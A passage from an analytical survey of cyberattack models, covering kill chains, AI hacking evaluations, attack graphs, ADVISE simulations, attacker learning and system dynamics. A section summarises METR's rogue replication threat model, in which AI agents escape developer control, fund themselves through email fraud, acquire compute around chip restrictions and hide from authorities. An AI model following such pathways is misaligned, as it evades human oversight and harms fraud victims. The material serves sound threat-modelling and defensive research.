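Weaponization and reconnaissance together account for more than half of the cost. The averages cover only 13 attacks, so one unusual case can change them a lot. Without the SolarWinds attack of 2020, the average cost of the last phase drops from $525,000 to $16,500. For six of the attacks, one expert made the estimate and a second only commented on it.

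The researchers then tested Gemini 2.0 Flash, an early 2025 model, on 50 hacking challenges related to the bottlenecks. It solved 11, including only one of the 12 hardest. Its success rate was 40% on avoiding detection, 30% on developing malicious software, 11% on reconnaissance and 6% on exploiting flaws. Avoiding detection matters mostly during installation and command and control, which were the two cheapest phases for the imagined expert. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that AI at the time mainly gave attackers more speed and scale, and that this model couldn't provide a breakthrough.

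A heatmap shows the possible cost savings, with the phases in columns and the types of attack in rows, but the text doesn't quantify them. The average shares indicate how much a saving in one phase would reduce the total cost of an attack. An attack with these shares would cost 18% less if AI halved the cost of weaponization, and 3% less if AI made installation free.

This arithmetic assumes that the cost of each phase is independent of the others. If better reconnaissance also revealed exactly which software the target runs, weaponization might become cheaper too. A quarter off the cost of weaponization would save another 9% of the total, and this saving would come from the interaction between the two phases. The survey could not measure this effect because the experts estimated the cost of each phase for one fixed attacker who repeated a known sequence of actions.

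Later results from the same company suggest that success at separate phases is a poor guide to success at a whole attack. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) says that Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hardest challenges, up from 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models. Each of these challenges tests a single bottleneck, such as writing an exploit for a known flaw. Gemini 3 Pro completed none of 13 new challenges from start to finish. These require several successive stages, for example reconnaissance, an exploit, a search of the network and a second exploit. A single success in ten or more attempts would have counted as solving a challenge.

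AI systems have since improved a great deal. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, reports that Anthropic's Mythos completed every task in a widely used hacking benchmark, and that a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK AI Security Institute. Test designers are also emphasizing steps that change an attacker's position more than they did before. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) describes a benchmark from the testing company Irregular that includes privilege escalation and reaching a restricted network.

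### Checkpoints and sources of new means

A model can treat a stage as a checkpoint, which the attacker either passes or fails, as a source of new means that make other steps easier, or as both. If the model records only whether installing a backdoor lets the attacker proceed, the installation is a checkpoint. If it also records that the attacker can use the backdoor to watch employees at work and learn their passwords, the installation is a source of means as well.

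In the three-step example, an attacker with skill 1 has chances of success of 50%, 27% and 4.7% at steps A, B and C, and completes all three 0.64% of the time. Suppose that completing B also gives the attacker a tool that lowers the difficulty of C from 4 to 2. The attacker's skill is still 1, but the chance of success at C rises to 27%, and the chance of completing the whole attack rises to 3.6%, more than five times as high as before.

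If every stage is only a checkpoint, an attacker who fails at C gains nothing from the attempt, but an attacker who got a tool at B keeps it and can try C again the next day with a 27% chance of success. A defender who stops an attack late may therefore have stopped only that attempt. This is a second reason for the early detection that Hutchins and colleagues recommend, since an intruder caught early has usually gained less.

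Kill chains also can't represent steps that help but aren't necessary, because they require every phase to succeed. Suppose the attacker could go straight from A to C, with B as an optional step to get the tool. The attacker has a 2.4% chance of success if they skip B, and about 5% if they try B first and go on to C whether or not B works. Much of what attackers do to prepare is optional in this way, such as learning more about a target than they strictly need.

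Treating stages as checkpoints is still reasonable for many purposes. It helps a defender decide where to put filters, and it requires less work from experts, who have to judge each stage only once. It works best when the attack is short, or when completing a stage gives the attacker little beyond access to the next one.

### Rogue replication

The clearest example of the other kind of model is *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes published in November 2024 for METR, a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. Its threat actors are AI agents that run without any human in control and make more copies of themselves. Nearly every step in the model supplies what the next one needs.

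The pathway begins when a capable model gets out of its developer's control, for instance because someone steals its weights or the developer releases them openly. Copies of the model then earn money, legally or by crime, and spend it on computing power to run more copies. The copies spread over many locations, so the authorities would struggle to find and shut down all of them. A large population of agents could then cause harm that a few could not.

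| Step | What it hands to the next |
|---|---|
| The model leaves its developer's control | Weights that the agents can copy |
| The agents earn money | A budget for computing power |
| They obtain computing power | Room to run more copies |
| They run more copies | More labour, to earn money and to stay hidden |
| They spread out and hide | Time to keep growing |

Clymer, Wijk and Barnes looked at existing crime to judge whether the money would be enough. They estimated that agents with 5% of the market for one kind of email fraud against businesses would take in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Buying specialised AI chips in bulk might be hard without a legitimate business, but they thought the agents could probably get around this, for example by using graphics cards sold for computer games.

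They found no decisive barrier to large-scale replication but disagreed about whether it would happen in practice. A market estimate shows how much money exists, but agents would have to win it from human criminals, who can also use AI, while banks and the police respond. The estimates also describe the models and markets of 2024.

A kill chain has an end, but money, computing power and copies form a loop, which system dynamics can describe with growth equations. If each copy earns more than it costs to run, the population can grow from a small start. If each copy earns slightly less, the population shrinks once the initial money runs out, even though the agents have completed every step by earning money, renting computers and starting copies. An evaluator who tests each of these steps once and records a pass or a fail would get the same results in both cases.

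The loop also means that an attacker with low starting capability may still succeed at a later step. A single agent with little money may be unable to hide from a determined investigation, so it would fail at that step in a model with a fixed attacker. The agents in METR's scenario reach the step later, with more money, more copies and more places to run them, even if their skill is unchanged.

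## State-based models that record access and knowledge

METR's scenario describes in words what each step provides for the next. State-based models represent this in a form a computer can process. They record what is true at a given moment, including what the attacker has gained so far, and this record is called the state. Each step changes the state, and the state determines which steps the attacker can take next or how likely they are to work.

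### What a step requires and what it provides

In *A Requires/Provides Model for Computer Attacks* (2000), Templeton and Levitt proposed describing each step of an attack by what it requires and what it provides. If one step provides what another requires, the attacker can take them in that order.

Templeton and Levitt call what passes between the steps of an attack "capabilities". A capability is a piece of information or a situation that some part of the attack needs. It is a single item, such as a password, and can be a fact about the target, such as a machine being out of action.

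Suppose a burglar wants to get into a locked study, and an analyst has written down four steps:

| Step | Requires | Provides |
|---|---|---|
| Force the kitchen window | A crowbar | Access to the house |
| Walk in with the cleaners | A uniform | Access to the house |
| Search the kitchen drawers | Access to the house | The alarm code |
| Drill through the study door | A drill, access to the house and the alarm code | Access to the study |

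Each row describes only part of a burglary, but a computer can match the last two columns to find two complete burglaries, one starting at the window and one starting with the cleaners. If someone adds a fifth row, "befriend the babysitter", which provides the alarm code, the computer finds four burglaries. The person adding that row doesn't need to know that the house has a study. In an attack tree, someone would have to decide which subgoals the babysitter belongs under.

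Phillips and Swiler's *A Graph-Based System for Network-Vulnerability Analysis* gives the example of an attacker who listens to a network and notices a user logging in to a remote machine. The attacker crashes the user's computer and takes over the connection. Any of several methods of crashing the computer will work. An analyst who learns of a new method can add it as a single entry, which makes it available in every attack that needs a crashed computer.

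A requires/provides model can therefore cover attacks that nobody has listed. It finds new combinations of steps, but someone still has to write down the steps themselves. If the burglar could also get the alarm code from the company that installed the alarm, and no row mentions this, the computer won't find it. The analyst can partly make up for such gaps by asking what would follow if the burglar had the code, without specifying how he got it.

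Linking steps also depends on consistent wording. If one analyst writes "access to the house" and another writes "being indoors", their steps will not connect unless someone notices that the two phrases mean the same thing.

### Attack graphs and privilege graphs

In the attack graphs that Phillips and Swiler described in 1998, each node is a state, which usually includes the machines the attacker has reached, the attacker's permissions on them, and any changes the attacker has made. Each edge is an action that leads to another state. Software would generate the graph from a library of templates for attack steps, a description of the network, and a profile of the attacker's initial capabilities. If a step provides something new, such as physical access to a machine or a program for cracking passwords, this overwrites part of the profile from that node onwards. In one example, an attacker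 wants to log in to machine M but can physically reach only machine B. The attacker uses a boot disc to take full control of B, then logs in to M as a user whom M accepts from B. Phillips and Swiler had not yet generated a graph of realistic size, even from 10 or 20 templates.

Privilege graphs are slightly older and record less. Each node is a set of permissions on a computer system, and each arrow is a way for someone with one set to obtain another, such as guessing a password. *Models and tools for quantitative assessment of operational security* (Dacier, Deswarte and Kaaniche, 1996) compares the graph to a maze of rooms joined by one-way glass doors. The intruder can see only into the next rooms, remembers every room already visited, and can work on several locks at once. Doors stay open once opened. In the paper's example, an ordinary user takes an average of one week to obtain another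 user's permissions by the direct attack. When the user can also take other routes, the average falls to about two days, mainly because of a route through five other sets of permissions. An administrator who examined only the direct attack would therefore overestimate the system's security by a factor of three.

Dacier and colleagues assume that the intruder breaks each lock at a constant average rate. If the rate is λ, the chance of success by time t is:

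P(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

At a rate of one success per week, the intruder has a 63% chance of success within a week and needs one week on average. The intruder collects permissions but does not get better at breaking locks, because the rate for each lock is the same whether the intruder attacks it first or tenth.

Ortalo, Deswarte and Kaâniche, in *Experimenting Quantitative Evaluation Tools for Monitoring Operational Security*, used this approach to monitor a large real system. According to Phillips and Swiler, related experiments could not always calculate the average effort an attacker needs, even for fairly small graphs. State-based models commonly have this difficulty because the number of states can grow very quickly.

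### How ADVISE describes an attack

Neither kind of graph includes much about what the attacker wants. *Model-based Security Metrics using ADversary VIew Security Evaluation (ADVISE)* (LeMay, Ford and colleagues, 2011) presents a method that simulates an attacker choosing each step in turn. The method is meant for people who build computer systems and need to compare designs before choosing one.

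An ADVISE model consists of an attacker profile and an *attack execution graph*, which connects each possible attack step to the access, knowledge and skill it requires and the goals it can achieve.

In one of the paper's examples, an attacker wants to embarrass a company by getting into its network, either from inside the building or from outside through the VPN that staff use to work remotely. The table shows how an analyst might describe the VPN step. The precondition comes from LeMay and colleagues, and the other values are invented.

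| Part of the step | What it specifies | The VPN step |
|---|---|---|
| Precondition | What the attacker must have, and must not already have | Internet access, and either the skill to break the VPN or a password for it; no access to the network yet |
| Time | How long an attempt takes, as a range of likely values | Two to six hours |
| Cost | What an attempt costs, whether or not it works | $500 |
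| Outcomes | The possible results and the probability of each | Success 60%, failure 40% |
| Detection | The chance that the defender notices, for each outcome | 5% after a success, 20% after a failure |
| Next state | What changes after each outcome | Success adds access to the network; failure changes nothing |

Each part can depend on the current state. For example, the analyst could specify that an attacker with a password needs only five minutes and always succeeds. An earlier step that provides the password would then make this step faster and more reliable. An ordinary attack tree can't represent this change because its values are fixed.

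The state consists of the attacker's access, knowledge and achieved goals. The attacker's profile includes a starting state, because an employee who turns against the company starts with more access and knowledge than an outsider. The profile also contains the attacker's skill levels, the value of each goal to the attacker, and how much the attacker cares about cost, payoff and detection.

### How the simulated attacker chooses a step

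At each point in the simulation, the computer finds all the steps whose preconditions the attacker meets and calculates how attractive each one is:

attractiveness = (w_C × C) + (w_P × P) + (w_D × D)

Here C, P and D are scores for cost, payoff and detection, each between 0 and 1. A low-cost step has a high C, and a step that the defender is unlikely to notice has a high D. The weights w_C, w_P and w_D come from the attacker profile. An attacker who badly wants to stay hidden has a high w_D.

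The attacker can always choose to do nothing, which normally has no cost and no risk of detection. ADVISE can therefore represent an attacker who can attack but decides it isn't worthwhile.

Only goals count as payoff, so a step that yields a password is attractive only to an attacker who looks further ahead. Suppose that tricking an employee into revealing a password costs $1,000 and works half the time, and that the password always leads, at no further cost, to data worth $20,000. If only money matters, an attacker who considers just the next step sees a $1,000 cost and no payoff, and does nothing. An attacker who looks two steps ahead sees an expected gain of $9,000 and tries the trick.

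LeMay and colleagues compare this to a chess player thinking several moves ahead. The profile sets a *planning horizon*, the number of steps the attacker considers. The computer draws a tree of every available step and outcome up to that horizon, then works back from the end, keeping only the best choice in each state, until it reaches the attacker's current choice. After each attempt, the computer picks an outcome at random, updates the state and the clock, and repeats the process. Many runs give averages, such as how long the attacker takes to reach a goal.

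The simulated attacker plans with the same probabilities that the analyst put into the model, so it is much better informed than the intruder in the maze, who sees only the next rooms. But it can also be shortsighted, because it plans only a limited number of steps ahead. An attacker that looks four steps ahead will ignore a password that is useful only six steps later, while a patient group might spend months preparing for that step. Looking further ahead quickly takes much more computation, because the tree grows exponentially with the number of steps.

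### Five attackers and two networks

LeMay and colleagues tested ADVISE on two designs for an industrial control system, the kind that runs power grids and water supplies. Both designs have an office network and a control network, with a firewall between them. In the first design, the *data historian*, a server that stores operating data, is in the office network. In the second, it is in a buffer zone between the two networks, called a demilitarised zone (DMZ).

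The model of the first design has 18 attack steps, eight kinds of access, four pieces of knowledge, two skills and five goals. The buffer zone adds two steps and one kind of access. LeMay and colleagues simulated five attackers for up to 500 minutes each, with a planning horizon of four steps. Four of the attackers want the data on the historian, and the fifth, the terrorist organisation, wants to run its own code on the control server.

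| Attacker | Weight on cost | Weight on payoff | Weight on detection | Without the buffer zone | With the buffer zone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nation-state | 0.01 | 0.40 | 0.59 | Gets the data | Gets the data, but more slowly |
| Lone hacker | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | Gets the data | Doesn't try |
| Terrorist organisation | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.15 | Can attack the control server | No change |
| Disgruntled employee | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Gets the data | Doesn't try |
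| Disgruntled administrator | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | Gets the data | Gets the data just as easily |

Without the buffer zone, the employee gets the data much faster than the nation-state, despite having less skill and money, because logging in from a desk is quicker than breaking in from the internet. Ranking these attackers by skill alone would put them in the wrong order.

The buffer zone stops both the lone hacker and the employee. The hacker has the technical skill, but the extra steps make the attack less attractive than doing nothing. The planning horizon could also matter, because the hacker would see no payoff at all if the extra steps put the data more than four steps away. The employee lacks the skill to reach the data in the buffer zone.

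These results show what ADVISE can do, but they are weak evidence about real attackers. The simulated hacker gives up because of the costs, weights and probabilities that LeMay and colleagues chose, and the case study doesn't compare the simulation with actual break-ins. A designer could still learn from it that the buffer zone does nothing to stop the terrorists, because their route to the control server doesn't pass through it. This finding depends more on the layout of the network than on any estimate of costs.

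### Skill stays constant

The employee in the case study can gain access and knowledge during the 500 minutes but cannot gain skill. In ADVISE, the analyst sets skill levels in the attacker profile before the simulation begins.

The fact that attacker skill is fixed in ADVISE is easy to miss, partly because the software version lists skill among its "state variables", along with access, knowledge and goals. Ford, Keefe and colleagues explain in *Implementing the ADVISE Security Modeling Formalism in Möbius* that the other three can change during a simulation, while each skill is a constant between 0 and 1,000. An attacker therefore doesn't become more skilled by breaking into more machines. Access can even decrease, since an attacker who shuts down a web server can no longer use it.

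A state-based model can still hold an attacker's skill fixed. ADVISE, for example, lets the attacker's access and knowledge change but keeps skill constant.

Assuming fixed skill is reasonable for the disgruntled employee, because few people become competent hackers in 500 minutes. It would be less reasonable over six months, or if the employee could ask a capable AI system for help, although that help would count as a resource and not as the employee's own skill.

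In the VPN example, a password works as well as skill, but it probably won't help at the next obstacle. The three-step example shows how gaining a password differs from gaining skill. An attacker with skill 1 has completed step A and still faces B, with difficulty 2, and C, with difficulty 4. Suppose that completing A gives the attacker nothing, gives them a password that lowers the difficulty of C to 1, or raises their skill to 2. The last column shows the chance of completing the same two steps against a second target, where the password doesn't work.

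| Gained at step A | Chance at B | Chance at C | Chance of both | Chance of both at a second target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 27% | 4.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| A password for C | 27% | 50% | 13% | 1.3% |
| One point of skill | 50% | 12% | 6.0% | 6.0% |

In this attack, the password helps more than the extra skill because it removes most of the difficulty of the hardest step. But the password helps only at that step, while the skill helps at both steps and just as much against the second target.

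Defenders can also undo many gains in access and knowledge. A company that discovers a break-in can change its passwords and disconnect the affected machines, which returns the intruder to roughly the starting state, but it cannot remove skill the intruder has acquired. A model that treats skill as fixed may therefore be accurate for the first attack but underestimate the risk of the next one.

Ford and colleagues allow the time, cost and chance of success of a step in ADVISE to depend on any access or knowledge in the state. An analyst could therefore approximate changing skill by adding an item of knowledge called "has practised on this type of lock" and making later locks of that type easier for anyone who has it. This works for one or two improvements but would be awkward for skill that rises gradually, because each item is either present or absent.

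State-based models can allow an attacker's skill to change. Phillips and Swiler wrote that their approach allows levels of attacker capability that "can change dynamically", although the gains they list are mostly access and tools. In *Expected Losses, Insurability, and Benefits from Reducing Vulnerability to Attacks*, Carlson, Turnquist and Nozick (2004) go further and let a successful breach turn a "weak" attacker into a "strong" one. An analyst who is unsure how skilled the attacker is could instead generate a set of graphs for different attacker profiles, as Janse van Rensburg, Nurse and Goldsmith propose in *Attacker-Parametrised Attack Graphs*. This covers a wider range of attackers but does not by itself model one attacker improving.

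### What the record would need for an AI attacker

The ADVISE state also doesn't track money or other quantifiable resources. A high cost makes a step less attractive, but the attacker has no budget that can run out or grow. This omission is minor when modeling an employee copying files, but it would be serious for METR's self-replicating agents, whose success depends on whether they earn more than they spend.

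The worm in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* fits this kind of model better. An analyst could record each captured machine as a gain in access and make the worm's later steps faster as it captures more machines. The assumption of fixed skill would also suit this worm, since its language model stays the same.

ADVISE fixes the attacker's skill in the profile, an assumption that would fail if an AI agent gained access to something more skilled than itself. Suppose an agent steals a password for a stronger AI model. ADVISE would record a gain in knowledge and then a gain in access, just as it would for a mailbox password. But the agent can now pass difficult work to the stronger model, which may improve its chances at every later step that involves writing code or planning. The analyst would have to foresee this and write the improvement into each of those steps separately.

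## Models in which the attacker's skill rises

An analyst who expects an attacker to improve can make skill part of the model's state instead of writing the improvement into each later step. Skill then rises when the attacker succeeds at something or has practised for long enough, and every later step that depends on skill becomes easier.

The modeller has to decide what raises the attacker's skill, by how much, and for which later steps. For example, picking one padlock may make a burglar better at picking all locks, or only padlocks of that brand.

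### The three-step example with rising skill

The attacker in the three-step example has skill 1 and completes the whole attack 0.64% of the time if that skill never changes. Suppose instead that each success adds one point of skill:

| Step | Difficulty | Skill on reaching the step | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| B | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| C | 4 | 3 | 27% |
| All three | | | 6.7% |

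The attack now succeeds about one time in 15, roughly ten times as often as before. Most of the difference comes from step C, where the attacker's chance of success rises from 4.7% to 27%.

The order of the steps now matters too, whereas with fixed skill the attacker completes all three 0.64% of the time in any order. An attacker who does B before A has a 27%, 73% and 27% chance of success on the successive steps, and completes all three 5.3% of the time. Starting with C and finishing with A lowers this to 2.1%, because the attacker faces the hardest step before getting any practice.

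Attackers can also learn from failure. An attacker with a fixed skill of 1 who gets five tries at step C has a 22% chance of succeeding at least once. If each failed try adds half a point of skill, the chance rises to 54%. Someone who knew only that the attacker eventually succeeded could not tell whether the attacker had learned or just kept trying.

### Students attacking a real computer system

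Some experimental evidence suggests that attackers improve partway through an attack. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment in which students attacked a Unix system of 22 workstations while other people were using it. The researchers wanted 10 to 15 attackers, and chose final-year computer engineering students who also worked with computers in their spare time. The students had ordinary user accounts, and the researchers did not plant any weaknesses.

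The pilot was mainly meant to test whether such experiments were feasible. It also led Olovsson and colleagues to consider what an attacker gains without breaking in, and they point out that legal activity can teach an attacker something useful for a later, illegal attack.

*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) uses data from intrusion experiments to propose that an attack has three phases. In the learning phase, breaches are rare, and a companion paper, *Security intrusion process* (1997), attributes any that occur more to luck than to deliberate action. Breaches are considerably more likely in the standard attack phase. They become less likely again in the innovative attack phase, presumably because the attackers have used up the well-known methods and must invent new ones.

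The times between breaches in the standard phase seemed to follow an exponential distribution. Under such a distribution, the chance of a breach in the next hour is the same whether the last one happened ten minutes or ten hours ago. The breaches were also statistically equivalent, which suggests that the students did not keep getting faster once they reached this phase.

A model in which skill rises early and then levels off fits these results better than one in which every success adds the same amount. If the attacker in the three-step example gained a point of skill from step A but none from step B, the whole attack would succeed 3.0% of the time instead of 6.7%. The results also give some support to Dacier, Deswarte and Kaaniche's assumption that the intruder in their maze breaks locks at a constant rate, provided the intruder is already past the learning phase.

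The three phases are a hypothesis that Jonsson and Olovsson drew from their data, so the same data can't confirm it. The students had permission to attack and no reason to fear arrest. In the pilot, the rules excluded some attacks that could have affected other users, and the researchers relied partly on the students' own reports. A professional intruder, or an AI agent that already knows the common methods, might start in the standard phase.

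### Forty students and three spam filters

Attack records make it hard to tell whether success makes attackers better. Suppose half of a group has skill 0, the other half has skill 2, and nobody improves. The skilled half is much more likely to complete step A, so the people who complete it have an average skill of about 1.5, compared with 1 for the whole group. An analyst might wrongly conclude that completing step A raises an attacker's skill by half a point.

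An experiment can avoid this problem by assigning people to groups at random. Alsuhibany, Alonaizi and colleagues (2013), in *Experimental Investigation in the Impact on Security of the Release Order*, divided 40 master's and doctoral students into two groups of 20 and asked them to get emails past three simplified spam filters. Each filter rejected messages that were too similar to earlier ones:

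- The simple filter looked only at the beginning of the message.
- The strict filter extended the simple filter's rules. It allowed less similarity and undid common tricks, such as adding spaces or writing "4" instead of "for".
- The unrelated filter worked like the simple one but looked at the end of the message.

All participants started with the same 512-character email. They could make up to 80 changes per try, and learned after each try whether the message had got through. One group faced the simple filter first and the strict filter second, and the other faced them in the opposite order. Both groups finished with the unrelated filter. The table shows each group's average time, in minutes, to beat each filter.

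| Filter | Group that began with the simple filter | Group that began with the strict filter |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 10.9 | 3.8 |
| Strict | 14.1 | 16.2 |
| Unrelated | 6.7 | 6.5 |
| All three | 31.7 | 26.6 |

Participants who had already beaten the strict filter took about a third as long to beat the simple one as those who had not. A difference this large would arise by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. Practice on the simple filter helped much less with the strict one, and the two-minute difference there could easily be due to chance.

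The evidence about total time is weaker. Alsuhibany and colleagues call the five-minute difference statistically significant, but it meets only a 10% threshold, not the more common 5%.

Starting with the hardest step helped attackers in the experiment, but it is the worst order for them in the three-step example. The results differ because every success in the example teaches the same amount, whereas participants who beat the strict filter learned most of what they needed for the simple one. A defender should therefore release the simple filter first to delay the moment when an attacker has beaten every filter, but release the strict one first if delaying the first breach matters more, since the strict filter lasted 16 minutes when it came first and the simple filter lasted only 11.

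Some of what the participants gained was knowledge rather than skill, because they could have passed it on in writing, such as the fact that a filter checks the start of the message. *Quantitative Analysis of the Release Order of Defensive Mechanisms* (Alsuhibany, 2014) reports that everyone who began with the strict filter worked out which part of the email the first two filters checked. In the other group, 14 of the 20 participants worked this out for the simple filter and 16 for the strict one. Getting quicker at disguising text would count as skill, but the experiment doesn't separate skill from knowledge.

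The result for the unrelated filter is harder to interpret. Alsuhibany and colleagues conclude that this filter forced participants back to the learning phase, but everyone had beaten two filters by then, so there was no unpractised group for comparison. Participants took about 6.6 minutes to beat the unrelated filter, while beginners took 10.9 minutes to beat the simple filter, which used the same method on a different part of the email. Some of what participants had learned may well have carried over.

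This was a small, artificial experiment. The participants were not experienced spammers, the researchers told them about several tricks in advance, and nobody took more than an hour. The paper and the later thesis also give different figures for how much similarity the strict filter allowed (45% and 65%), so it is unclear how much harder that filter was to beat. The experiment is good evidence that practice can help a lot with a closely related task, but it provides little evidence about how much an intruder would learn over several months inside a company's network.

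### Models built from the experiment

Alsuhibany's thesis turns these results into two models. The first is a stochastic Petri net, a diagram in which tokens move between places after random delays. When the attacker breaks a filter, a token moves to a place that represents the attacker's knowledge. The number of tokens there determines the rate at which the attacker breaks the next filter, and these rates come from the experiment. For example, the attacker breaks the simple filter at an average rate of 0.09 per minute if it comes first and 0.26 per minute if it comes after the strict one.

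The model gives total times of 31.1 and 25.8 minutes, close to the measured 31.7 and 26.6. The same measurements went into the model, so the match shows that it reproduces its inputs but is not a successful prediction.

Alsuhibany also used the Petri net to try an order that the experiment had not included, with the unrelated filter between the simple and strict ones. The total rose to about 35 minutes. This result depends on the assumption that the unrelated filter cancels whatever the attacker learned from the simple one, so that the strict filter takes 16.2 minutes rather than 14.1. People might forget or get confused in this way, but the experiment did not test this.

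The second model is a Markov decision process, which represents a series of choices where the outcome of each choice depends only on the current state. The state is the list of filters the attacker has already broken, and the defender chooses which filter to release next. As in ADVISE, the computer works backwards from the end of the attack, but it keeps whichever choice gives the longest remaining time. If the unrelated filter always comes last, starting with the simple filter gives 10.9 + 14.1 + 6.6 = 31.6 minutes, and starting with the strict filter gives 16.2 + 3.8 + 6.6 = 26.6 minutes. Under this model, the defender should therefore release the simple filter first.

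A defender can compare two orders by hand, but the method is useful when there are more filters. A defender could release ten filters in 3.6 million orders, but there are only 1,024 possible sets of broken filters. The model can leave out the order of past successes only if that order doesn't affect the attacker's current ability. Alsuhibany's evidence for this is that both groups took about the same time to beat the unrelated filter. But with only 20 people in each group, the data are also consistent with a true difference of about three minutes in either direction, nearly half the average time.

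### Beginners who learn

*Performance modelling and analysis of systems under attack and misbehaviour* (Almutairi, 2022) adds learning to an attack graph with five weaknesses and six routes to the target. The model uses PEPA, a formal language for describing a system as components that carry out actions at random times.

Almutairi starts with three fixed attacker profiles. A beginner can only run existing attack code, an intermediate attacker can also modify it, and an expert can write new code. If a search for suitable code succeeds 20% of the time, the fastest route takes the beginner 430 units of time, the intermediate attacker 190 and the expert 150. Ready-made code can make up for much of the beginner's lack of skill. When searches succeed 80% of the time, the beginner's average time from one of the two entry points falls from 465 units to 178, while the expert's falls only from 156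 to 136.

Almutairi then lets the beginner learn. Each weakness has a counter that rises as the attacker gains knowledge of it, and a higher count makes failure less likely. Almutairi describes this as learning from failed attempts, but in the equations the counter rises at a fixed average rate while the attacker works on the weakness, whether or not an attempt fails. On the fastest route, slow learning reduces the beginner's time from 430 units to 365, and learning ten times as fast reduces it to 260.

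Even a beginner who learns fast is slower than an intermediate attacker who learns nothing. This is partly because the beginner has to start again at each new weakness, since the model keeps a separate counter for each one. The beginner also never learns to modify code. The attacker in this model therefore gains something closer to knowledge of a particular target than to skill.

In a separate version, only the defender learns. This raises the expert's time on the fastest route from 150 units to 175 or 200, depending on how fast the defender learns. If defenders also learn during real attacks, a model in which only the attacker improves will overestimate the danger.

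### How much skill does a success add?

The first increase in one of Almutairi's counters cuts the rate of failure by 90%. For the weakness that is hardest to exploit, an attempt's chance of failure drops from 60% to 13%. Almutairi chose these values by hand and acknowledges that there was no real system to derive them from or to check the results against.

The gain of one point per success in the three-step example is also a guess, and changing it makes a large difference:

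| Skill gained per success | Chance of completing A, B, C in that order | Chance if B comes before A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64% | 0.64% |
| 0.25 | 1.2% | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 6.7% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 27% | 17% |

Halving the gain from 1 to 0.5 cuts the chance of success to about a third of its original value, and doubling it to 2 makes success four times as likely. The error would usually be larger in a longer attack, because each success affects every later step.

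The spam filter experiment gives a very rough idea of realistic values. When the chance of success on each try is low, an extra point of skill makes success almost 2.7 times as likely, so it should cut the time needed by about the same factor. By this measure, beating the strict filter first added about one point of skill against the simple filter, since the average time fell from 10.9 minutes to 3.8. Beating the simple filter first added only about 0.1 points against the strict one.

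With a gain of 0.1 points per success, the attacker in the three-step example would succeed 0.8% of the time, barely more than with fixed skill. The same experiment could therefore justify either ignoring learning or multiplying the chance of success by ten, depending on how much the attacker learns about the later steps from the earlier ones.

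## System dynamics: stocks, flows and feedback

The attackers in the previous models become more capable by completing particular steps, such as breaking a spam filter. Attackers can also gain capability gradually. For example, a criminal group earns money from many small frauds, spends some of it on better equipment, and loses some when the police freeze its accounts. No single fraud matters much, but the balance between earnings and losses determines whether the group can eventually afford a larger attack.

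System dynamics is a method for modelling amounts that build up and run down. Forrester and colleagues developed it at MIT in the 1950s to study industry and management, according to *A System Dynamics Model of Information Security Investments* (Behara, Huang and Hu, 2007).

### Stocks, flows and loops

*A system dynamics glossary* (Ford, 2019) defines the basic terms. A stock is an amount that accumulates, and a flow is a movement into or out of it. If an attacker is hijacking other people's computers, the number of computers the attacker controls is a stock. Computers flow in when they are infected and flow out when their owners clean them.

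A feedback loop exists when an effect influences its own cause. In a reinforcing loop, change leads to more change in the same direction. For example, hijacked computers send out infected emails, which hijack more computers. A balancing loop counteracts change. As more computers show signs of infection, more owners notice and clean them. Most systems contain both kinds of loop, and the stronger one at a given time determines whether the stock grows or shrinks. A loop may also include a delay, such as the weeks before an owner notices anything wrong.

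An attack graph could record that the attacker controls machine B and has the password for machine M, whereas a system dynamics model would usually record only that the attacker controls 4,000 machines and is gaining 300 a week. This loses a lot of detail, so the method is poor at finding a route through a particular network. It works better when the attacker takes many similar steps and the total matters more than any one of them, as when accumulating computing power, money, copies of an AI system or known methods of attack.

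### Growth minus loss

Suppose an attacker starts with 100 units of resources, which grow by 20% a month through crime and investment. Defenders take away 15% a month. The rule for each month is:

resources next month = resources now × (1 + growth − loss)

The attacker's resources therefore grow by 5% a month and reach about 323 units after two years. The table shows what happens if defenders remove more resources.

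| Monthly growth | Monthly loss | Net change | Resources after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15% | +5% | 323 |
| 20% | 19% | +1% | 127 |
| 20% | 21% | −1% | 79 |
| 20% | 25% | −5% | 29 |

Whether the attacker ends up stronger or weaker depends on whether growth or loss is larger. Raising the loss from 19% to 21% makes only a modest difference in two years, but after ten years the attacker has 330 units with a 19% loss and 30 with a 21% loss.

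If one step of an attack requires 200 units of resources, an attacker with 100 units will always fail at that step in a model that keeps resources fixed. If the attacker's resources instead grow by a net 5% a month, the attacker will have enough for the step in the fifteenth month.

Delays help the attacker. If defenders could remove 25% of the attacker's units each month but needed six months to notice the problem, the attacker would have about 299 units by the time the defenders started. After two years the attacker would still have 119 units, compared with 29 if the defenders had started at once.

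Growth can't continue at the same rate forever, because the attacker runs out of easy victims or cheap computers. A simple way to add a ceiling is to make growth slow down as resources approach some maximum, here 1,000 units:

growth = 20% × (1 − resources / 1,000)

With losses of 15%, the attacker has 172 units after two years instead of 323. Resources level off at 250, where growth has also fallen to 15%. The attacker can still take the 200-unit step, but only after three years. If defenders raise losses to 18%, resources never rise above 100 and the attacker cannot take the step. Because of the ceiling, defenders can block this step without removing resources faster than the attacker could at first replace them.

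### When attacks encourage more attacks

Behara and colleagues built a small model in which successful attacks lead to more attacks, while a company's security spending limits them. When the company divided its spending equally among five kinds of protection, attacks fell and levelled off at about 4,000. When it followed the common practice of spending everything on detecting attacks and fixing the weaknesses they revealed, attacks fell more slowly and levelled off at a higher number.

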